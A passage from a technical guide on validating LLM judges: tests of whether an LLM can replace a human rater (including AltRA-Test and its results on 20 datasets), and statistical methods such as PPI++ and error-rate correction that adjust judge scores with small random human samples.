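| Margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
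| p-value for equivalence, LLM | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| p-value for equivalence, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |

GPT-4o mini passed on films and failed on political statements. The data don't support the conclusion of He et al. that LLMs can replace people more readily in matters of preference than in matters of knowledge. A failed equivalence test doesn't prove a difference, and on PolitiFact, swapping in the LLM left alpha almost unchanged. Random labels came closer to passing there than the LLM did, and the estimated margin varied a lot from run to run.

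Part of the trouble is that the group had 43 raters, so replacing one could hardly change alpha. Another part is that the test's formula uses the number of bootstrap samples as its sample size. These samples are drawn at random from the answers already rated, to estimate uncertainty, so a researcher can lower the p-value by drawing more of them without collecting any new ratings. On MovieLens, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of samples grew.

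### AltRA-Test

Both of these tests follow individual raters from answer to answer, so every rater has to grade many of the same answers. Crowdworkers often grade a handful and leave, and many public datasets don't record who gave which rating. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, found that 11 of the 20 datasets they collected did not meet the earlier tests' requirements. Their alternative, from a team that includes all three inventors of the alternative annotator test, needs only three or more ratings per answer, from anyone:

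1. Draw a new sample of answers at random from the dataset, with replacement.
2. For each answer drawn, pick three of its human ratings at random.
3. Make a copy of these three in which the LLM's rating replaces one of them, also picked at random.
4. Calculate alpha for the human panels (R_h) and for the mixed panels (R_m).
5. Calculate R_m − R_h + 0.1 × (1 − R_h), where the last term is the margin.
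6. Repeat this several hundred times. The LLM passes if the result is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

The margin adapts to the task. If alpha among people is 0.90, the LLM may lower it by 0.01, and if it is 0.20, by 0.08. The factor of 0.1 means that disagreement in the panel may grow by a tenth. What this implies for the LLM follows from counting pairs. Let d be how often two people disagree and x how often the LLM disagrees with a person. Two of the three pairs in a mixed panel include the LLM, so if the LLM uses each label about as often as people do, the condition is

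(d + 2x) / 3 ≤ 1.1 × d, which gives x ≤ 1.15 × d

If two people disagree on 20% of answers, the LLM passes only if it disagrees with them on less than 23%, by a statistically significant margin.

Omar and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated ratings, where they knew the correct labels and could make the LLM more or less accurate than the people. With 200 answers, 98% of the more accurate LLMs passed and about 1% of the less accurate ones did. With 100 answers, 88% of the more accurate ones passed. Questions with only two possible labels were harder, and even with 200 answers the figure was 82%. Among settings that let through fewer than 5% of the less accurate LLMs, AltRA-Test accepted more of the good ones than either of the earlier tests, especially with few answers. (For a fair comparison, the researchers changed the Statistical Turing Test into a non-inferiority test.)

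These simulations were also used to choose the factor of 0.1, so they show the test at its best. The equivalence version of the test needed far more data. An LLM exactly as accurate as the human raters passed 7% of the time with 100 answers and 52% with 300.

### Eighteen models on twenty datasets

Omar and colleagues then ran AltRA-Test on 18 LLMs and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, with up to 300 items from each dataset. Not every LLM accepts every kind of input, so there were 201 combinations of LLM and dataset. With a default prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, the LLM passed in 71 of them (35%). When each LLM used the best of up to five prompting methods, it passed in 95 (47%). The second figure is somewhat generous, since trying several methods on the same items gives an LLM several chances to pass by luck.

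The dataset mattered more than the model or the prompt:

| Dataset | What people rated | Alpha, people only | Alpha with an LLM in the panel | Default verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Stars given in a restaurant review | 0.72 | 0.77 to 0.79 | all pass |
| Flickr8k-Expert | Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.85 | none pass |
| Persuasion | Persuasiveness of arguments | 0.31 | 0.01 to 0.18 | none pass |
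| Loneliness | Intensity of loneliness in a text | 0.90 | 0.18 to 0.61 | none pass |

No LLM passed on a dataset of hate speech either. The best judge narrowly failed on the captions, lowering alpha by 0.02 against a margin of 0.013. On loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, but the best LLM still reduced alpha by almost a third, so a task can be clear to people and still be hard for a model.

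Of the 20 datasets, MultiPref is the closest to what LLM judges usually do, because it records how strongly people prefer one chatbot answer to another. Agreement on it, measured by alpha, was 0.28 among people, 0.33 with Gemini 3.1 Pro in the panel and 0.24 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best across all the datasets, passing on 16 with at least one prompt. In 49 of the 71 default passes, agreement within the panel was higher with the LLM than without it, so the LLM was probably better than a typical extra rater from the same pool.

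One dataset, CIFAR-10H, made it possible to check whether the test, which is based on agreement, also tracks accuracy. It has photographs of animals and vehicles with known correct labels, and people chose the correct label 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good support for the test on a simple task with right answers, but the same check can't be run on persuasiveness, which has no known correct labels.

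About 100 items were often enough for an LLM to pass. Among LLMs that passed with 300 items, each needed an average of 70 to 150, except for one small model that needed 225. These averages exclude LLMs that might have passed with more than 300.

### What the verdict depends on

A researcher who wants an LLM to pass can choose a generous margin. In the study by Calderon and colleagues, almost every LLM failed with a margin below 0.05 and almost every one passed with a margin above 0.3, so most verdicts between those values depend on the margin chosen. The recommended margin is also, oddly, largest for experts, though mistakes often do the most harm in work that needs experts. But any decision to replace people depends on how much loss is considered acceptable, and stating a margin opens that judgment to criticism. Readers can judge the margin best if researchers fix it before seeing the results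 and also report the smallest margin with which the LLM would have passed.

An LLM can easily match careless raters. Calderon and colleagues warn that someone could recruit weak raters on purpose, and that their test can't fully prevent this. They ask researchers to describe the raters and report how well they agree. If there is only one trusted expert, researchers can use that person's grades as the standard and test whether the LLM comes closer to them than non-experts do. This version suits a developer who would otherwise use crowdworkers but wants grades like an expert's.

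**Shared errors.** Like any comparison with human ratings, a replacement test can't reveal a mistake that the LLM shares with all the raters. Omar and colleagues simulated a milder form of this problem, in which each item had one tempting wrong label. Only 2% of the less accurate LLMs passed when both people and the LLM were drawn to that label, and 91% of the more accurate LLMs passed when only people were. These results are reassuring about tempting mistakes, but the test could detect the less accurate LLMs because they still made more mistakes than people did.

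**Minority views.** AltRA-Test draws its panels from all the ratings of an answer, so a large group of raters counts for more than a small one. In simulations with two groups that saw the task differently, an LLM usually passed if it followed the larger group and rarely passed if it faithfully followed a much smaller one. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group when every view matters.

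In DICES-350, 123 people rated the safety of chatbot replies. Four LLMs passed the test with all raters together, but only Gemma 3 12B also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters. These failures are a reason to look further but don't prove bias, because they were narrow and running 13 tests makes an LLM more likely to fail one by chance.

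**Agreement among people.** The margin of AltRA-Test grows as people agree less, and when their ratings are close to random, random labels do no harm. In simulations, an LLM that labelled at random never passed when alpha among people was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6% to 12% of runs when alpha was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when alpha was below 0.05. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets have an alpha that low. Four of those five record which of two generated images, web pages, voices or videos people prefer, a kind of judgment developers often want to automate. If people's preferences agree this little, clearer rating instructions would help more than a cheaper rater.

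### What a pass does not license

A pass applies only to the LLM, prompt, task, criterion and pool of raters that were tested. Changing any of these calls for a new test, for the same reasons that agreement figures don't carry over reliably from one setting to another.

A pass also doesn't justify replacing the whole panel, because all three tests replace only one person's rating and keep the others. If two raters' grades correlate at 0.6, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the mean of three raters a reliability of 0.82, compared with 0.60 for one rater. A developer who replaces all three with an LLM that is only as good as one of them loses that gain, and averaging repeated runs of the LLM won't recover it.

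Passing also doesn't rule out differential error, because none of the tests considers which model wrote an answer. In the example with raters A, B and C, the LLM contradicted all three people on 10 of 100 answers and still passed with a margin of 0.15. If two models had written 50 answers each, and all 10 were bad answers from the same model that the LLM wrongly accepted, these errors alone would raise that model's pass rate by 20 percentage points.

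## Correcting machine scores with a small human sample

A developer can combine human ratings with machine scores. The judge scores every answer, people rate a small random sample of the same answers, and the developer uses that sample to estimate how far off the judge's average is. Even a judge with a large bias can be useful here, so the requirements are looser than in a replacement test.

### The basic estimator

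Suppose a judge passes 78% of a model's 1,000 answers. People rate 50 of them, chosen at random, and pass 70%. The judge passed 80% of the same 50, so it was 10 points too generous on the sample. The correction takes those 10 points off its overall average:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human − judge) on the sample
= 0.78 + (0.70 − 0.80) = 0.68

The corrected score is right on average for any judge. Let M be the judge's average over all 1,000 answers and H the average if people rated them all. In a random sample, the expected human average is H and the expected judge's average is M, so the expected corrected score is M + (H − M) = H. The judge's bias cancels whatever its cause, so the correction doesn't require knowing whether the judge favors long answers or its own style.

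The correction is unreliable if the sample isn't random. Suppose half of the answers are long, and the judge overrates those by 20 points but scores the short ones correctly. A random sample will show an average error of about 10 points. If people rate only short answers because they are quicker to read, the sample shows no error and the correction does nothing.

The method corrects average scores but leaves individual scores unchanged, so it does not help a program that uses the judge to block or publish answers one at a time.

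In *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied this idea to ROUGE and similar metrics using control variates, a standard statistical technique. Angelopoulos and colleagues published a more general version in *Science* in 2023 and named it prediction-powered inference (PPI). Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) note in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the two methods are equivalent for estimating a model's average score.

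### What the judge adds

The human average on the sample, 0.70, is also unbiased. The judge's contribution is precision. How much it contributes depends on how well its verdicts track the human ones, answer by answer. Suppose the 50 answers in the example look like this:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| People pass | 34 | 1 |
| People fail | 6 | 9 |

The three possible estimates then have these margins of error:

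| Estimate | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 1,000 answers | 0.78 | ±0.03 |
| People alone, 50 answers | 0.70 | ±0.13 |
| Corrected | 0.68 | ±0.10 |

The judge's scores alone give the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the judge's bias, so raw scores can produce false findings that look certain.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ (lambda):

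corrected score = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the basic estimator, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human ratings. If human and judge scores have equal variance, the basic estimator is less precise than the human ratings alone whenever the correlation between the two scores is below about 0.5. The best λ is the covariance of the two scores divided by the variance of the judge's scores. Here that is 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75, which gives a corrected score of 0.685. In large samples, the estimator with the best λ is never less precise than the human ratings alone.

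With the best weight, n human ratings are worth as much as a larger number of them would be without a judge:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N))

N is the number of answers that the judge scores, including the n that people rate, and ρ² is the squared correlation between human and judge scores. With n = 50:

| ρ² | Judge scores 1,000 answers | Judge scores unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|
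| 0.2 | 62 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 81 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 116 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 208 | 250 |

The judge has to score many more answers than people do, because the gain is zero when n = N. Having the judge score more than 1,000 answers, though, increases the gain much further only if the judge is very good.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a high ρ². If 90% of a model's answers are good and a judge marks a random 10% of all answers as bad, the two agree on 82% of answers, and the judge's average is correct. But its verdicts are unrelated to quality, so ρ² is zero and adding the judge's scores doesn't make the estimate from human ratings more precise.

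Arawjo uses simulations to propose that a judge is worth using if its ρ² is at least about 0.4 and not worth using below 0.2. At 0.4, each human rating in the simulations counted as roughly 1.5 ratings. For pass-or-fail verdicts, these thresholds correspond to a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6 and 0.43. They are rules of thumb for whether a judge is worth the effort. With 30 human ratings and 300 machine scores, a ρ² of 0.4 adds the equivalent of 17 ratings, which may not justify the work of building a judge. Thirty ratings are also too few to establish whether a judge is above or below 0.4. If the sample shows a ρ² of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.79.

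A low ρ² can come from noisy human ratings as well as from a weak judge. When Chaganty and colleagues tried the method on summaries and answers to questions, it saved only 7% to 13% of the human ratings, because the metrics were weak and the raters were noisy. For the overall quality of summaries on a 3-point scale, ratings of the same summary varied as much between raters as quality varied between summaries. Even a perfect metric would have a ρ² of only 0.5 with single ratings, and could at most double the value of each rating. The raters also edited the summaries, and the amount of editing gave a second, much less noisy measure of quality. Using it raised the maximum gain from a factor of 2 to about 3.8, but it cost $0.40 per summary instead of $0.15.

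### The factor-of-two limit

How good can ρ² get when a developer evaluates a new model that may be better than any available judge? Dorner and colleagues proved that the judge can then at most double the value of the human ratings. The proof assumes that:

- the true score of each answer is yes or no, such as correct or incorrect
- people rate a random sample, and the estimator is unbiased
- the judge's verdicts match the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are right

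Under these conditions ρ² is at most 0.5, so 1 / (1 − ρ²) is at most 2. The last condition describes tasks where judging an answer is about as hard as producing it. For example, a judge without a reference answer to a yes-or-no question has to answer the question itself, so its agreement with the true scores equals its accuracy.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right and the judge makes 20 mistakes. The judge is most useful if it catches all 20 bad answers and wrongly fails 20 good ones. Even then, only half of the answers it fails are bad. ρ² is 0.375, and each human rating counts for at most 1.6 ratings used without the judge. If the judge's mistakes are instead to pass all 20 bad answers, it passes everything and adds no information. As the model and the judge both approach perfect accuracy, the best possible ρ² rises towards 0.5 but never exceeds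 it.

The rows for 0.6 and 0.8 in the table above are consistent with this, because they require a judge that is better at judging than the model is at answering. Reference answers can make a judge that good. Suppose a model gets 120 of 200 answers right, and a judge with references wrongly fails 5 good answers and wrongly passes 5 bad ones. The judge's ρ² is 0.80, so 50 human ratings are worth over 200. Dorner and colleagues also derived a looser limit for better judges, which is 4 instead of 2 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model.

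On MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often far below 2. The gain rose somewhat when the judge gave a probability instead of a verdict. These judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured gains are weak evidence about current judges. The proof doesn't depend on a judge's age, though it doesn't cover human grades on a scale with more than two levels.

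When a laboratory tests its strongest model on open questions, a judge can cut the number of human ratings needed by at most half. The reduction is larger when the judge grades answers against references or when the laboratory tests smaller models.

### Correction by error rates

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the human sample in another way. They estimate a and b, the shares of good and bad answers that the judge passes. The earlier formula for the judge's expected score, b + p(a − b), then gives the true share of good answers, p:

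p = (judge's score − b) / (a − b)

The formula comes from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. In the running example, a = 34/35 = 0.97 and b = 6/15 = 0.40, which gives (0.78 − 0.40) / 0.57 = 0.67.

This method works better when the developer reuses an old human sample to correct scores on new answers of a different quality. Suppose half of the answers in the old sample were good, and the judge passes 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. It scored that sample 0.60, which is 10 points too high. In a new batch, 80% of the answers are good, and the judge scores it 0.78. Subtracting the old 10 points gives 0.68, which is below the true 0.80. Correction by error rates gives (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.80. It works because a and b can stay the same when the share of good answers changes, even though the average error changes with that share.

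The correction loses precision because dividing by a − b magnifies any error in the estimates of a and b. In the running example the margin is ±0.17, wider than the ±0.13 from the 50 human ratings alone. If half of the answers are good and the judge is equally accurate on good and bad ones, it must be right at least 85% of the time for the method to beat human ratings alone, even with unlimited machine scores. Lee and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena to test whether seven judges were accurate enough, and none was, though Claude Opus 4.6 was close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the judge, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If humans can rate a fresh random sample of the answers under test, PPI++ is the better choice.

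### Comparing two models

Human ratings of one model's outputs can't safely correct another model's machine scores. With the basic estimator, using one human sample for both models subtracts the same number from both scores, which leaves the gap between them unchanged.

Correcting one model's score with error rates measured on another can make the comparison between them less accurate. In the earlier example of a judge that rewards the worse model, A scores 0.62 and B scores 0.65, although their true accuracies are 0.60 and 0.50. B scores higher because the judge passes more of its bad answers. If the developer measures the error rates on A (a = 0.90 and b = 0.20) and uses them for both models, A's corrected score is (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.60, which is correct. B's is (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 0.64, so its false lead grows from 0.03 to 0.04.

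Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers, and Mistral Large judged them. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates, one sample for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
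| Error rates, a sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, a sample for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Youden's J, which equals a − b, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. PPI++ got the direction right but overshot, and its interval just misses the true value. An unbiased method can still give a wrong estimate in a particular sample, and with a judge this weak, the result depends almost entirely on the human labels.

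Fiedler recommends measuring J for each model and treating a difference as a warning against sharing a sample between them. Finding no clear difference is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, where the two models were practically equal, the same judge's J did not differ detectably between them, yet the shared sample produced a false gap of 8.9 points. PPI++ was off by about one point.

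Correction can reverse a judge's ranking of two systems when people have rated outputs from both. Arawjo simulated a student's comparison of two versions of an interview-practice program. The new version was truly 1.5 points better, but the judge's bias toward longer feedback put it 0.08 points behind. The student then rated a random 15 of each version's 60 pieces of feedback, without seeing which version each came from. The corrected estimate put the new version 1.43 points ahead, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

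The correction worked without the student having to find out that length was the problem. Over 60 simulated repetitions, the average gain was 0.24 points with the raw scores and 1.46 with the corrected scores. The correction changed the verdict in about 63% of the repetitions, so the result was not due to a lucky sample. The data are synthetic and the bias was designed to hide the gain almost exactly, so the example shows that such a reversal can happen but not that it is common.

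### How many ratings, and of which answers

To plan a study, a developer can start from the number of human ratings that would be enough without a judge, n*. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* turns the effective-sample formula around to find how many are needed with one:

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

For example, 200 human ratings measure a pass rate of 70% to within about 6 points. If ρ² is 0.7 and the judge scores 2,000 answers, 65 human ratings give the same precision. Matching that precision takes at least n* × (1 − ρ²) human ratings, which is 60 here, however many answers the judge scores. With 100 human ratings, about 350 machine scores are enough to match it.

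The value of ρ² has to come from a pilot study or earlier work on a similar task, and overestimating it will leave the study too small. Whatever the value, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human ratings per model and sets an absolute minimum of 15, because PPI can perform worse than human ratings alone when there are very few of them.

The simplest design gives every answer the same chance of a human rating. The developer can instead give a higher chance to the kinds of answers that the judge scores inaccurately, if those chances are set in advance and the estimate corrects for them. The correction weights each difference between the human and judge scores by the inverse of the answer's chance of selection, so an answer with a 5% chance counts twice as much as one with a 10% chance.

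Having people rate a larger share of the answers where the judge is weak saves a modest number of ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* gives an example with two kinds of answers, 500 with a ρ² of 0.8 and 500 with a ρ² of 0.3, and a target of 200 effective ratings. The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, 94 in total. Giving every answer the same chance of being rated would take about 101. The largest saving in the paper is 12.9%, when the two kinds have ρ² values of 0.8 and 0.1. When the values are 0.6 and 0.3, the saving is barely 2%. A developer who isn't sure where the judge is weak therefore loses little by choosing answers at random with equal chances.

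If a comparison uses the same questions for both models, people should rate both answers to each question in the sample. The correction then applies to the difference between the two answers' scores, so the difficulty of the question cancels out.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates the correlation between a judge's scores and people's from a small number of human ratings. The method has other language models score all the answers and draws 20 random subsets of the answers. It then picks the subset in which the judge's correlation with those models is closest to its value on the full set, and people rate only that subset. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, this reduced the average error of the estimate by 18.7% compared with a single random subset, and it reached the same accuracy with 32.5% fewer ratings.

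Unell and colleagues accept possible bias in exchange for a smaller typical error. This is reasonable when a developer wants to know whether a judge is good enough to use, but it is a poor basis for correcting the judge's scores, because the correction depends on each answer having a known chance of selection.

### Keeping the tuning data apart

The answers that people rate for the correction must not be used to build the judge. Suppose a developer looks at the 6 bad answers that the judge passed in the running example and edits the prompt until the judge fails them. The measured error on the sample falls from 10 points to almost zero. If the edits fix only those 6 cases, the judge scores the other 950 answers as leniently as before, and the corrected score rises back towards 0.78. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments like this to p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives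 a significant result. Tuning needs its own set of rated answers, from a pilot study or a random split made before anyone looks at the data.

Perfect agreement on a small sample can also mislead, because the correction then makes no allowance for judge errors on other answers. Arawjo suggests adding two invented answers per model to the human sample, one where the judge is slightly too strict and one where it is slightly too lenient, and disclosing this. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the margin of error now reflects the chance of such errors.

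### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler each offer a checklist for published results. Together they ask for:

- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and the data used to tune it
- how the developer chose the answers for human rating, and how many there were for each model
- who the raters were, how well they agreed and how their ratings were combined
- ρ² for each model and, for pass-or-fail verdicts, the judge's success rates on good and bad answers
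- whether the scores are raw or corrected, by which method, and whether models shared a human sample
- the confidence interval, the sources of uncertainty it covers, and the effective sample size

### The procedure

1. Define the criterion, and have at least two people rate a pilot set. If they can't agree, fix the instructions before building a judge.
2. Tune the judge on one part of the pilot set, and estimate ρ² on the other part. Then freeze the model and the prompt.
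3. Decide how precise the result has to be, and calculate n from n*, ρ² and N. If ρ² is below 0.2, or n is close to n*, use human ratings alone.
4. Run the judge on every model's answers to all the questions.
5. Choose at least 30 questions at random. Have people rate every model's answers to them, without seeing the models' names or the judge's scores.
6. Calculate ρ² for each model on this sample. If it turns out to be very low, report the human ratings alone, and don't adjust the judge on these answers.
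7. For each model, take the human average on the sample and add λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample). To compare two models, do the same with the differences between their answers.
8. Calculate the standard error as √(variance of the human ratings / effective sample size). For small samples or significance tests, use software made for the purpose, such as Arawjo's free package evalstats.
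9. Publish the corrected result with its interval and the details in the checklist, even if the judge's agreement with people looks excellent.
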